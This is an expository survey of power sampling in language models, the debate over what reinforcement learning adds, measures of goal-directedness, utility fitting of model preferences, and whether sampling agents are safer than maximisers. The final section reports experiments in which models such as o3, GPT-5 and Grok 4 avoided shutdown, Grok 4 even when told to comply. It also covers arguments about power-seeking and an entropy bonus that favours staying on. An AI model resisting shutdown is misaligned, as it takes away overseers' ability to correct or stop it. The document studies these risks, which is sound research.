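Later samplers are faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor for each promising token by generating a few trial continuations, which cuts the delay more than tenfold. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens are almost certain and that uncertainty is concentrated at a few decision points. Their program revises only around those points. It scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's method.

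### Do these programs sample from the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that these methods raise scores but reject the usual explanation. At high α, the ratio of the old and new texts' probabilities outweighs the correction in Karan and Du's acceptance rule. The program then rarely keeps a rewrite unless it is more likely than the old version, so it reaches a likely text and stays there. A rival method, Power-SMC, writes many drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run with 64 drafts, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

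If these programs work by finding likely texts, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues wrote 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, this search scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. On GPQA, it did worse than low temperature alone with all three models they tried, but writing complete drafts and picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better than Power-SMC.

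Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, which brought the models much closer to it than the samplers get. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method. But Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% it reached with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, and they report no score for it.

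The collapse follows from the definition, because each additional token can only lower a text's probability. Suppose a model writes one particular bare answer 1% of the time, and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely worked solutions. With α = 4, the bare answer has a weight of 10⁻⁸, and the million solutions together have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸. The model would almost always give the bare answer, although it originally showed its working 99% of the time. The approximate samplers avoid this because they don't sample accurately from the target distribution.

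The scores for complete drafts show the same effect on a smaller scale. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, picking the draft with the highest total probability scored 62.6% on MATH500, slightly worse than taking a single low-temperature draft. Picking by the average per token, which removes the penalty on longer drafts, scored 67.2%. So the whole-text probability that defines the power distribution doesn't seem to be what makes power sampling work.

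### The sampler as a maximiser

The power distribution is also the answer to a maximisation problem. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, show that it is the policy with the highest value of

E[log p(text)] + (1/α) × entropy.

This is the softmax rule again, with whole texts as the actions, log-probability as their value and α as β, because exp(α × log p) = p^α. For the three texts and α = 2, the scores are:

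| Way of writing | Share of ab | Average log-probability | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 45% | −1.07 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| Temperature ½ | 40% | −1.09 | 1.09 | −0.55 |
| Power distribution | 57% | −1.01 | 0.98 | −0.52 |
| Always the likeliest text | 100% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

The power distribution ranks first. Halving the temperature ranks below ordinary sampling because, in this example, it makes the texts less likely and slightly more random.

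Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the same distribution from the KL-penalised training objective, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. The power α is then 1 + β, so power sampling at α = 4 corresponds to β = 3.

Training can also replace power sampling. Tomihari and Sato had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 practice problems by power sampling, then trained the model to imitate those answers. Its score on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of ¼, it reached 72.2%, slightly above the 71.4% from power sampling itself.

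It is therefore hard to treat sampling and maximising as opposites in language models. Karan and Du's program contains no reward and only drafts and revises, yet its target distribution is the one an agent would choose if it valued likely text and some variety. A model trained by reinforcement learning also samples its tokens. The two differ in their reward, which is correctness for the trained model and, implicitly, the base model's own log-probability for power sampling. Raising α without limit turns the power sampler into an ordinary maximiser of likelihood.

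### Likely answers and right answers

Likelihood is not utility, and Tomihari and Sato work out when raising one raises the other. If r is the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

d/dα E[r] = Cov(r, log p),

where the average and the covariance are both under the power distribution. A higher α therefore helps on a given question only if the correct answers tend to be the likelier ones. If ba is the only correct text in the example, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts the success rate from 27.5% to 21%.

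As a control, they ran power sampling on a model with random parameters. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but the model still got every problem wrong. They also assigned artificial rewards to a real model's answers, and the gain from power sampling rose roughly in line with each reward's covariance with log-probability. In one case, power sampling led the real model to a correct answer about a parallelogram, but the text presented output from Python code that nobody had run. Such text can be likely because people often post code with its output.

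Zenn and Geiping tested how closely likelihood and correctness are related, using eight methods of generating answers and six sets of problems. Across different questions, answers that a model gave a high probability tended to be correct more often, so its probabilities help indicate which questions it can answer. Among several answers to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero, except on MATH500, the problem set for which power sampling's results are best known. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all six sets, even with its best settings.

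One reason for the mismatch is that a text's probability depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose a model gives one answer probability 0.6, spread evenly over ten wordings, and another probability 0.4 in a single wording. With α = 2, their weights are 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the power distribution gives the less favoured answer 82% of the time. The favoured answer is chosen less often because its probability is divided among ten wordings, each of which is unlikely. This is the reverse of the red bus and blue bus problem, where softmax over equally good answers gives too much probability to the one with many paraphrases.

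Voting avoids this. The model samples many answers, and a program takes the most common final result, however the model worded or derived it. In the example, voting would usually pick the answer whose probability is 0.6. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting the votes by each text's probability mostly made the results worse. For questions with one right answer, it is therefore sensible to sample several times and take the most common result.

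### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Karan and Du's results revived a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Many researchers had come to think that it mainly *sharpens* the model, making it more likely to write solutions it could already produce. If so, better sampling might replace much of this training.

The main evidence for this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

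Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to 0% on the second. The average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success at large k. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to 25 easy-looking problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

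Reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a problem with no correct attempt gives the training nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round, more than 99.9% of rounds contain no success. For example, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had seen only single-step tasks learned nothing about two-step tasks from reinforcement learning. Another model, which had seen some two-step solutions, improved by 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but the gain had vanished by 512 attempts.

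Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested sharpening more directly by measuring how much of the benefit of training they could reproduce in the base model. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of that benefit in three pairs of models. Much of the gap between this and Karan and Du's far better result comes from their different baselines. Zhang and colleagues measured gains over the base model at a temperature of 0.6, while Karan and Du's base scores don't include the improvement from lowering the temperature.

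Power sampling did not consistently improve results on harder competition problems from the AIME. Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at about 4% of positions.

| Method (Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems) | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
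| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token at the points of difference | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at the points of difference | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most were ordinary changes of wording, and inserting "Wait", a token the trained model favours, by a fixed rule made performance worse. Using the base model's most likely token at the same points recovered much less of the gain, so the trained model does more than commit to tokens the base model already rated most likely.

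This counts against the claim that training simply favours what the base model finds likely. It is weaker evidence about power sampling as a target, because Talwar and colleagues' criticism suggests that the program didn't reach that target. The program also left more answers unfinished or repetitive on the AIME problems. The experiment doesn't refute the milder claim that training favours correct solutions that the base model would occasionally write. By 256 attempts, the base and trained models had solved the same share of problems, about 61%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that training creates solutions the base model couldn't reach.

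Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition? (2025)* uses a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training set excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer form built on it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use those forms. The base model could write them but very rarely used them for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts.

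*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on chained pairs of problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with training on single problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. These are average success rates, so the base models might still be able to solve the same chains given enough attempts.

The two sides may partly be describing the same change. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by improving steps that the model can already manage. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes each step 90% reliable, the model completes the solution 35% of the time, which can look like a new ability. Since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability,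 calling a solution "new" can only mean that the model was unlikely to produce it before training in a realistic number of attempts.

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and the training runs were often short. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and call for longer training and more interaction with an environment. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in which a model given prolonged reinforcement learning beat its base model even when both were allowed many attempts.

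Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. If the model sometimes writes complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that some attempt succeeds. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that reliably carried out each step still gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

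## What does a uniform or skewed action distribution say about an agent's goals?

A language model may assign a high probability to a token because the token was common in its training text, or because training rewarded answers that used it. The probabilities can look the same in both cases. This ambiguity arises whenever someone tries to infer an agent's goals from its action distribution.

A uniform action distribution gives no evidence that an agent has a goal, though it doesn't prove that the agent has none. Suppose an agent presses each of ten buttons a tenth of the time. It may not care what the buttons do, or it may care but not know which button does what. It may know and care, but follow the softmax rule at β = 0, where values have no effect on choice. It may also be hiding its next move from an opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. A uniform distribution fits all of these explanations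 equally well. Labelling the buttons would help to separate them, because an agent that was merely ignorant would start pressing the one it wants.

An agent that presses button 7 half the time may value what the button does, or it may have a habit of pressing it. If the agent is a language model, it may choose 7 because that number followed similar questions in its training text. To tell these explanations apart, we could rewire the machine so that button 3 does what button 7 used to do, and tell the agent. An agent that values the result should switch to button 3, whereas one acting out of habit should keep pressing button 7.

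### Small differences over many steps

A slight skew can matter a lot when a task takes several steps. Suppose one of ten actions is right at each step, and a single mistake ruins the task. The table shows how often an agent completes the task. The second column gives the β at which a softmax agent would be that accurate if the right action were worth 1 unit more than each of the others.

| Chance of the right action | β | Completes 5 steps | Completes 100 steps |
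|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | Practically never |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 in 3,125 | Practically never |
| 90% | 4.4 | 59% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 9.1 | 99.5% | 90% |

An agent that is right 20% of the time gets five steps in a row right 32 times as often as a uniform sampler that is right 10% of the time. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time fails most 100-step tasks.

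Error correction makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices every mistake and can retry the step, it always finishes, and 100 steps take it about 101 attempts. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, it finishes about 90% of the time. So failure on long tasks is weak evidence that an agent has no goal, because it may only lack a way to recover from mistakes.

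Evidence also accumulates over many choices. After ten choices, an agent that goes left 55% of the time is hard to tell from one that tosses a fair coin. After 1,000 choices, its behaviour will typically be about 150 times as likely under the 55% hypothesis as under the fair-coin hypothesis.

### Counting actions and counting outcomes

A uniform choice of actions rarely gives a uniform choice of outcomes. Suppose nine of the ten buttons dispense tea and one dispenses coffee. An agent that presses buttons uniformly gets tea 90% of the time, and an observer who sees only the drinks may conclude that it loves tea. To get each drink half the time, it would have to press the coffee button nine times as often as any single tea button. (This is the problem of near-duplicates that the red bus and the blue bus raised for the softmax rule.)

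The same thing happens when several routes lead to one place. If a walker takes ten steps and tosses a fair coin to choose left or right each time, all 1,024 sequences of steps are equally likely. Of these, 252 end where the walk began, and only one ends ten steps to the right. The walker therefore ends up back at the start about a quarter of the time, even without having that as a goal.

An outcome is evidence of a goal only to the extent that it happens more often than it would if the agent chose uniformly at random among its actions. That baseline depends on how we divide up the actions, and no division is obviously neutral.

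### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The score that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese makes this comparison exact. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. We start with a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible. In a Markov decision process, these are the softmax policies for that utility function, one for each β. The score of a policy π is

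max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where π_β is the softmax policy, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the average is over what the agent really does. The score is how much better the best softmax model predicts the agent than a uniform guess does.

A uniform policy scores zero. No policy can score less than zero, because the uniform guess is the softmax policy at β = 0. A uniform policy can't score more than zero either, because no model predicts uniform choices better than the uniform distribution does.

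For a single choice between two actions, we can find β by hand. The mouse has a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β gives a softmax mouse the same average utility as the real one. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A softmax mouse gets the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β is about 0.69. The model then matches the mouse's action probabilities exactly, with an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. Doubling the utilities would leave the score unchanged.

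An agent can be consistent and still score low if we test for the wrong goal. For example, an agent might always choose B when the utility function we test values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0. The best softmax model has a β of about 0.22 and gives B a probability of only 42%, so the agent scores 0.23 out of a possible 1.10. With a utility function that ranks B highest, it scores 1.10.

The score adds up over decisions, so 100 separate trips by the 80% mouse score 19. It therefore measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and an agent may score low just because it had few chances to show a goal.

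MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. The score stayed high when the program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those.

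A search of this kind can also mistake means for ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant target only through an intermediate step, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the target. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal early, but the agent may not value the intermediate step for its own sake.

The result depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If utility can depend on the policy's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, as in Rohin Shah's construction. Scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. An agent can also score low because it pursues something the observer didn't measure. The score covers only the situations an agent actually meets, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves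 lead them into different situations.

### Bad at getting what it wants, or good at getting something else?

Two descriptions fit the movements of a mouse that reaches the cheese only 20% of the time equally well. The mouse may dislike cheese and avoid it with a β of 0.69, or it may like cheese and pursue it with a β of −0.69, which makes it worse than chance at getting what it likes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if we knew what an agent would do in every possible state, we couldn't rule out any reward function. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy, including all the agent's skills and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward.

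The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Suppose someone who says she wants to lose weight eats cake every evening. Here are some explanations of her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| To be healthy and enjoy some cake | Sensibly, but with a weakness for whatever is in the fridge |
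| To be unhealthy and avoid cake | The reverse of the line above |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. An explanation that yields the whole policy can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The three empty explanations at the top add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest available. The sensible one also has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether she likes cake.

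The claim that sensible explanations are longer has been argued but not proved, because nobody has written such an explanation out in full. The point about reversal is much firmer, since it requires only a programming language in which adding a minus sign makes a program very little longer.

If a machine tries to learn what people want by watching them, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits their behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Yet people do infer each other's goals, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply these.

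Softmax with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation, but it treats every regular failure as a preference. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 95% of occasions, fitting a softmax model to her choices gives smoking a utility 2.9/β higher than abstaining.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and also swapped the order of the options.

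They then fitted a noisy utility to each outcome x, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. This is the maximiser with noisy values from the derivation of softmax, but with bell-curve noise in place of Gumbel noise.

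The fit improved as models grew. If answers were chosen by coin toss, preferences would be circular in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. Large models also gave a lottery a value close to the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

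Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Swapping the order of the options, like rewiring the buttons, helps separate a preference for an outcome from a tendency to choose a particular letter. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose "A" every time, or "B" every time, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Its choices were then completely skewed within each order, but averaging over both orders gave 50% for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a model's way of expressing indifference when it must answer, and averaging did make the utilities fit better. But the model might simply favour one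 letter, which would produce the same pattern when the outcomes are about equally good.

### What happens when the questions change

The rankings persisted through many small changes, including translation into other languages and different labels for the options, but disappeared when the model could decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

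The neutral answers suggest that the forced choices magnify slight leanings, though they don't prove that the model values all lives equally, since it may have been trained to give them. An exchange rate can magnify those leanings further. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × log N + b. If two countries share the same a, an exchange rate of ten lives to one requires their b values to differ by only 2.3 × a. Suppose the number of lives barely affects the model's answers, so that a is 0.1, and both variances are 1. At an exchange rate of ten to one, the model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life just 56% of the time.

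Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of it to the same alternative. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often the model's chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5% of cases on average. Six models took the test with and without written reasoning:

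| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six. Size did not clearly help, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best of the three. This counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale.

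The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The lowest score was 10.1%, from a base model whose choices followed the general upward trend very closely. But the dips can't be the result of confusion about which version is better, because the models picked the better one 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. Failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, the skew in these answers reflects frequencies in the training text more than any goal.

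Utilities can also differ with the form of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a described user would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. If the user would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both have the same listed price, the first should be worth $50 more in a direct comparison. The answers to the two kinds of question differed greatly, and no single set of dollar values fitted them all. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result is a warning to people who build shopping assistants and is weaker evidence about what the models themselves might want.

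### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won, and this outcome was one the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries, seeing the task but not the outcome.

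| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

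However, the last row shows that consequences can affect how well a model works. The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, whereas most of the ranked outcomes were about whose lives to save, and a model's preferences among those outcomes may be weak. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a ranking from forced choices needn't motivate anything, but weaker evidence that models have no goals that motivate them.

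### Fitting goals and mistakes together

A more careful approach is to estimate an agent's values and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three open models playing games about sharing money and protecting a common resource. Its utility function has weights for a player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. A softmax rule then turns values into choices, with extra terms for tendencies to repeat the last action, look only one step ahead and discount the future, and for lapses in which the agent picks uniformly at random.

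The pattern of mistakes helps to distinguish a finite β from lapses. If an agent takes A 73% of the time and nearly all its other choices are B, worth 9, a finite β explains the mistakes. If it takes C, worth 0, as often as B, lapses explain them better. Other causes are harder to distinguish. A player who contributes little to a shared fund may not care about the partner, or may not have thought about later rounds. Abels and colleagues also had to fix the total size of the weights before they could estimate β.

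The researchers compared the fitted weights with answers to 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. Ten of the tests were already established, and the researchers designed the other five. The answers did not consistently predict how the models played. But weights fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, so the choices seem to reflect something stable that the tests did not measure.

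The researchers had also told the models what to value, using 24 written character descriptions, so they could check the fitted weights against those instructions. The weights broadly matched. This check matters because the fitting procedure assumes that β is never negative, and behaviour alone can't test that assumption, because a model that aims to protect the environment and acts on that aim behaves exactly like one that aims to harm it and reliably fails.

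## Is an AI that samples safer than one that maximises?

If observers can't tell for certain what an AI values, its developers may release it with a slightly wrong utility function. A maximiser is especially vulnerable to such mistakes, because an action is more likely to rank highest if its estimated value is too high.

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 3.2 on average, or about 4.9 if the agent compares a million plans. When the plans' real values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real, so searching is still worthwhile. The greater danger is a plan that makes the evaluation itself fail. For example, an AI that picks plans by predicting how a human judge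 would rate them might find one that gets a perfect rating by confusing the judge.

The three actions worth 10, 9 and 0 show how much sampling can help. Suppose the agent wrongly values C, the worthless action, at 20. The table shows the average utility it actually gets.

| Agent | With the right utilities | With C wrongly valued at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 0 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 9.73 | 0.0006 |
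| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 7.98 | 3.92 |
| Uniform | 6.33 | 6.33 |

Softmax at β = 1 offers almost no protection, because it takes C nearly every time. At β = 0.1 the agent still averages 3.92 when C is worthless, but it averages 2.02 less than the maximiser when the utilities are right. It beats the maximiser only if the chance of error is above about one in three. If C were a disaster instead, sampling would beat maximising at much smaller chances of error, but the agent would still cause the disaster in 59% of the cases where the error occurred.

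### Do arguments about maximisers apply to softmax agents?

Some people think the usual worries about AI depend too much on the assumption that it will maximise. They argue that estimates of distant outcomes are so uncertain that a planner which picked the highest one would mostly be picking noise. They conclude that a sensible planner would spread its choices, much as the softmax rule does, so real systems won't behave like the maximisers that people worry about.

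But softmax spreads choices only among actions with similar estimated values. If an agent values staying on by 10 more than letting people shut it down, it stays on 99.995% of the time under softmax with β = 1. If the gap is 5, it still does so 99.3% of the time.

The two sides are concerned with different errors. Spreading choices across actions can limit the harm from many small, unrelated errors, because no single estimate determines what the agent does. But if the goal is wrong, the same bad action can score far above the others every time. Softmax helps little against that unless β is so low that the agent also does its task badly.

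An AI that samples can still behave consistently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all write by sampling, yet they avoided shutdown and went on to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

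When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the original result.

The entropy bonus can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose it can shut down, which is worth 0, or stay on for five steps with ten actions at each step, none of which earns anything. A maximiser is indifferent. Under the soft Bellman equation at β = 1, having ten actions to choose from makes each step worth log 10 ≈ 2.30, so staying on is worth 11.5. The agent stays on 99.999% of the time, because there are 100,000 ways to stay on and one way to shut down. If the designer replaces the bonus with a penalty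 for departing from a uniform choice at each step, both options are worth 0 and the agent shuts down half the time.

### Why many kinds of agent would tend to stay on

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising. One of their examples is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple.

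There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. A fruit gets the 10 in four of them, so a maximiser survives in those four. A softmax agent at β = 1 is also more likely to survive than die in those four, but it dies 99.3% of the time when the ghost gets the 10. If β is below about 0.096, the agent is more likely to survive than die under all six assignments, because it survives in two of the three endings.

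The chance of survival, averaged over the six orderings, is exactly two-thirds at every β, because each ending has each utility in the same number of orderings. A *satisficer*, an agent that accepts anything good enough, has the same average chance if it picks at random among the endings worth at least 5. So making the agent's choices more random doesn't make it less likely to survive on average.

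Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its settings make it favour death, we can rearrange them so that it favours survival. In Pac-Man, the settings are the utilities, and we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. If there are always n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same settings twice, then the settings that make it favour survival outnumber those that make it favour death by at least n to 1, which is 2 to 1 in Pac-Man. A program that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable.

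They speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers can direct a useful general method towards many different tasks. This seems plausible, but the theorem counts possible goals and doesn't give the probability that an AI will have any of them, since developers don't assign utilities by shuffling them. The count also depends on how we divide up the endings, as with the buttons that dispensed tea and coffee. If we distinguished ten ways of being killed by the ghost and gave each its own utility, most orderings would favour death. The argument works best where staying on really does leave an agent with many more outcomes to choose from.

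*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the idea to goals that an agent might learn. The agent is in a new situation, where one action shuts it down. Every state it can reach is new, so its training doesn't determine how it values those states. If the agent cares enough about later rewards, any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on, which is at least 90% if n is 9.

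Thorstad objects that this count gives the probability of avoiding shutdown only if all those reward functions are equally likely. He compares an AI in a new setting to someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. The person probably won't steal it, because the new case resembles the old ones. Modern AI systems also generalise from similar cases, so one that has learned to obey shutdown requests may well obey them in a new setting. This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it is less reassuring if training includes few shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that adding more could improve safety.

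In another paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would actually pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the last describes a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI with many goals may have some that count against seizing power.

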